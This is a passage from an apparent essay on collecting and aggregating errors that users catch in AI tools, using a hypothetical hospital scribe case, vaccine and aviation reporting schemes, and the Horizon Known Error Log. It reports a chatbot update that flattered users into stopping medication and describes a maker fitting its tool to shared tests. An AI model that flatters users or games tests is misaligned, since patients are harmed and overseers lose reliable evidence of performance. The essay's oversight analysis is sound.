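Another part of the AI Act is better suited to errors that users catch. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after sale, and the amendment requires the Commission to publish a template for these plans by September 2027. The template could include a question about how the provider collects errors that users have corrected.

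Hospitals' internal reporting systems are more open. The standard American reporting forms have categories for near misses and unsafe conditions as well as for harm, and federal law gives reports to registered patient safety organizations some protection from use in lawsuits. But in 2012, the US health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff probably report an even smaller share of the errors they catch, because filling out an incident form can take much longer than correcting a dose.

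Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news coverage, so they rarely include errors that a user corrected. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases also leave out most of what an investigator would need. Two crashes of the same self-driving car might get the same labels even if the car failed to detect a braking vehicle in one and misread a stop sign in the other.

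### Collecting reports to find patterns

All of these channels except the aviation scheme were built mainly around single events, but one wrong note shows little about an AI scribe. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people affected by a particular AI system report specific problems with it. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they show a pattern. The researchers knew of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

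Dai and colleagues' main model is the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, because some people would have developed it anyway. Analysts therefore look for possible side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. The system helped establish that Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of heart inflammation mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have identified that group sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

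They contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints to banks and requires them to reply. This is first-order problem solving, because it may fix a customer's own problem but isn't designed to find out whether thousands of others have it too. Academics have found worrying patterns in the same complaints, so the data were good enough to reveal them.

Comparing groups requires some care, because a group can file more reports either by having more errors or by being more willing to report them:

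Observed ratio = (e₁ × r₁) ÷ (e₂ × r₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in two groups, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of errors that each group reports. Suppose physicians report errors in six of every 1,000 telephone consultations and one of every 1,000 visits in person. The observed ratio is 6. If physicians report the same share of errors in both settings, errors are six times as common by telephone. If they are at most twice as likely to report a telephone error, errors are still at least three times as common by telephone. The administrator needs only a plausible limit on the ratio between the two reporting rates, not the rates themselves. Dai and colleagues describe a method that relies on a similar assumption to detect discrimination in lending.

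Social media already does some of this informally. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples, others recognised the problem, and OpenAI reversed the update within about a week. But Dai and colleagues point out that this problem could easily go viral because it affected almost everyone and the examples were funny or shocking. Posts about an AI scribe that mishandles one kind of prescription are less likely to spread, because the error affects fewer people and isn't funny or shocking.

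The scheme's strengths and limits depend on who runs it. The maker can fix the tool and knows when it changed, but can also ignore the results. An outside organization can apply pressure but sees little beyond the reports. A hospital that uses the tool can warn its own physicians and complain to the maker as a customer, and it may hold both the drafts and the finished notes.

Hospitals can find some patterns without asking users to report anything. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects the output of imaging AI along with radiologists' reports, and uses software to check whether the two agree. A hospital can compare its results with those of other hospitals. If agreement drops at one site after an update, somebody should look at the scans. But agreement will also rise if radiologists begin to accept the AI's misses.

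Incidents involving AI agents need more detailed records, because the cause of a failure may lie in the model, the surrounding software, a web page the agent read or a tool it used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the random seed, the tools the agent had and their versions, and the non-sensitive parts of its activity log. Developers should keep the full log for a set period in case investigators need it, along with a record of what changed in each version.

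These records would help explain what an agent did, but not how the user worked around its errors. If a developer always checks which folder the agent is in before letting it delete anything, the log may show only successful deletions. The report therefore also needs to describe the workaround.

### From one report to a test

Suppose a physician notices that her AI scribe makes mistakes when a patient has to reduce a steroid dose in steps. This example is invented, though physicians in the scribe study made similar complaints. Her hospital has a short form that fills in the technical details automatically:

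| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The patient has to reduce a dose in steps |
| Error | The draft gives the starting dose and leaves out the reductions |
| Compensation | She reads the whole schedule aloud at the end of the visit |
| Version | 4.2 (automatic) |
| Evidence | Recording, draft and signed note (automatic, with restricted access) |

The hospital's safety team searches for similar reports from the past three months and finds 14. With hers, that makes 15 reports from nine physicians in four departments. Some describe the problem as one with steroids and others as missing instructions, but all involve a dose that changes over time.

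The team then tries to reproduce the fault with actors reading scripts. In 50 recordings with a constant dose, the scribe makes one mistake. In 25 where the doctor gives each reduced dose in milligrams, it makes three. In another 25 where the doctor says something like "halve it after a week", it makes 21. The physician was right that changing doses cause trouble, but the main trigger is how doctors describe them. Her workaround succeeds because she gives the numbers when reading the schedule aloud.

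Next, the team estimates how often the error occurs in practice. The hospital had 50,000 visits with the scribe during those three months, and the pharmacy's records, which don't depend on the scribe, show that 1,500 of them led to a prescription with a changing dose. The team picks 200 of these at random and compares the recordings with the drafts and the signed notes:

| | Wrong in the sample of 200 | Estimate for all 1,500 |
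|---|---|---|
| Scribe's draft | 60 (30%) | 450 |
| Signed note | 6 (3%) | 45 |

Physicians corrected 90% of the errors but reported only about 3% of them. The estimate for signed notes is rough, since six errors in a sample of 200 would be consistent with about 15 to 100 wrong notes overall. But the table shows the tool's performance separately from its users' performance. An incident system that recorded only harm might have had no entries.

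The hospital sends the maker its scripts, and the maker adds them to the tests it runs before each release. Version 4.3 handles "halve it after a week" correctly in 24 of 25 recordings, but it now adds an end date that nobody mentioned to six of the 50 constant-dose prescriptions. The team notices because it had kept those recordings in the test. If it had tested only the original complaint, it would have approved the update.

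Finally, the team tells the nine physicians and everyone else who uses the scribe what triggered the error, which version fixed it, and that they should now check constant doses for invented end dates. The physician who sent the report can stop reading schedules aloud. This step is easy to skip, but skipping it can discourage future reports. Allegheny County's screeners stopped leaving feedback partly because they heard nothing back.

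The whole process would take too much work for any hospital to do it for every complaint. A team might try to reproduce only faults that could cause serious harm or that several people report, and sample real cases only for the faults it reproduces. Hospitals using the same scribe could also share the work.

### Blame, effort and mistaken reports

A physician who reports that she signed a wrong note creates evidence against herself. The aviation scheme reduces this risk by removing names and sending reports to someone who can't punish the reporter. That would help in hospitals too, and reporting a caught error is less dangerous because the error never reached the patient. But the aviation scheme protects pilots only from the FAA's penalties, not from lawsuits. That protection also gives pilots a reason to report because they have penalties to fear. A software developer who corrects a coding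 agent has no license to lose, so a promise of immunity would give her no reason to report.

For most users, the larger obstacle is probably effort. The time spent filling out even the short form physicians used at Davis would add up over a full day of patients. The form should therefore collect only what software can't record, mainly the trigger and the compensation. The maker can supply the version and the log automatically. It could also detect when a physician has made the same correction five times and ask her about it once, instead of waiting for her to complain.

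Enthusiastic reporters will still have too much influence. In the scribe study, one physician wrote nearly a third of the comments. Counting how many people report a problem, rather than how many reports it receives, helps, but the random sample works better because it includes patients whose physicians never submit reports. Dai and colleagues would also let people other than the direct user report problems. A patient reading her own note might notice that it omits a symptom her physician has forgotten.

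Many reports will be wrong about the cause, as the steroid example was. Others will be wrong about the error itself, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct mark. The team therefore shouldn't turn reports directly into warnings or rules, but these mistakes matter less if somebody tries to reproduce each fault first. AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54 because they typed too slowly, so if an attempt fails, the team should call the reporter or watch her work before closing the case.

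Once a maker has the test, it may also train its tool to pass it without fixing the wider problem. In the example, the scribe might learn "halve it after a week" but still fail on "go down by a third every Monday". The hospital can guard against this by keeping some scripts to itself and writing new ones for each version. If the scribe gets 98% of the shared scripts right but only 70% of the new ones, the maker has probably fitted its tool to the test. Repeating the random sample of real visits is slower, but it is harder to train the tool for because the maker doesn't know which visits the team will pick.

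### The Horizon Known Error Log

A list of known defects can also make people comfortable with them. From 1999, Britain's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the branch's subpostmaster responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data, and others lost their savings or businesses covering shortfalls that may never have existed.

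Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log. Its entries described the symptoms of a fault, what staff knew about its cause, and how to deal with it when a branch called. They recorded workarounds with much of the detail that a good error report needs. But subpostmasters could not see the log, and many later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else had the problem.

One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could make a transfer within a branch count more than once and so create a false shortfall. The underlying problem dated from 2000, and Fujitsu did not fix it until 2006. That year a Fujitsu support specialist wrote in an email that the problem had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. The staff knew how to recognise it and respond to it, which probably made it easier to tolerate.

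In another case, Horizon could record the same delivery of cash several times. Fujitsu investigated in 2015 after a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, reported a large discrepancy, and found 112 such incidents over about five years. Branch staff or later accounting corrections had already fixed nearly all of them, but each fix changed only one branch's accounts and left the fault in place.

When more than 500 subpostmasters sued, the Post Office resisted disclosing the log, arguing that it did not control it. In its formal defence, it described the entries as minor issues, often too trivial to justify a system-wide fix, and said that, as far as it knew, none could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts. Once disclosed, the log became important evidence against that position. Experts for both sides used it and Fujitsu's support tickets to trace individual bugs. In December 2019, Mr Justice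 Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon's reliability.

Fujitsu was right to keep the log. Without it, the faults would still have existed, and the subpostmasters would have found them much harder to prove. The harm came from keeping the log secret and from treating a fault as dealt with once it was logged. If subpostmasters had been able to read the log, some could have matched their shortfalls to a known fault before they paid or pleaded guilty.

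A list of AI errors should be open to the people who use the tool and, where possible, to those it affects. Each entry should include the person responsible for the fix, a deadline, and how often the error occurs, including the times users correct it. If the deadline passes without a fix, someone outside the team that maintains the tool should decide whether people can keep using it. That person should see how many errors were caught as well as how many got through.

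Such a list may be used as evidence in court, which gives makers a reason not to keep one. Regulators could require them to. The aviation scheme destroys its original reports to protect the people who filed them, but an AI scheme would need to preserve the technical record. It can remove the physician's name and still keep the version, the trigger and the date the maker first heard about the error.
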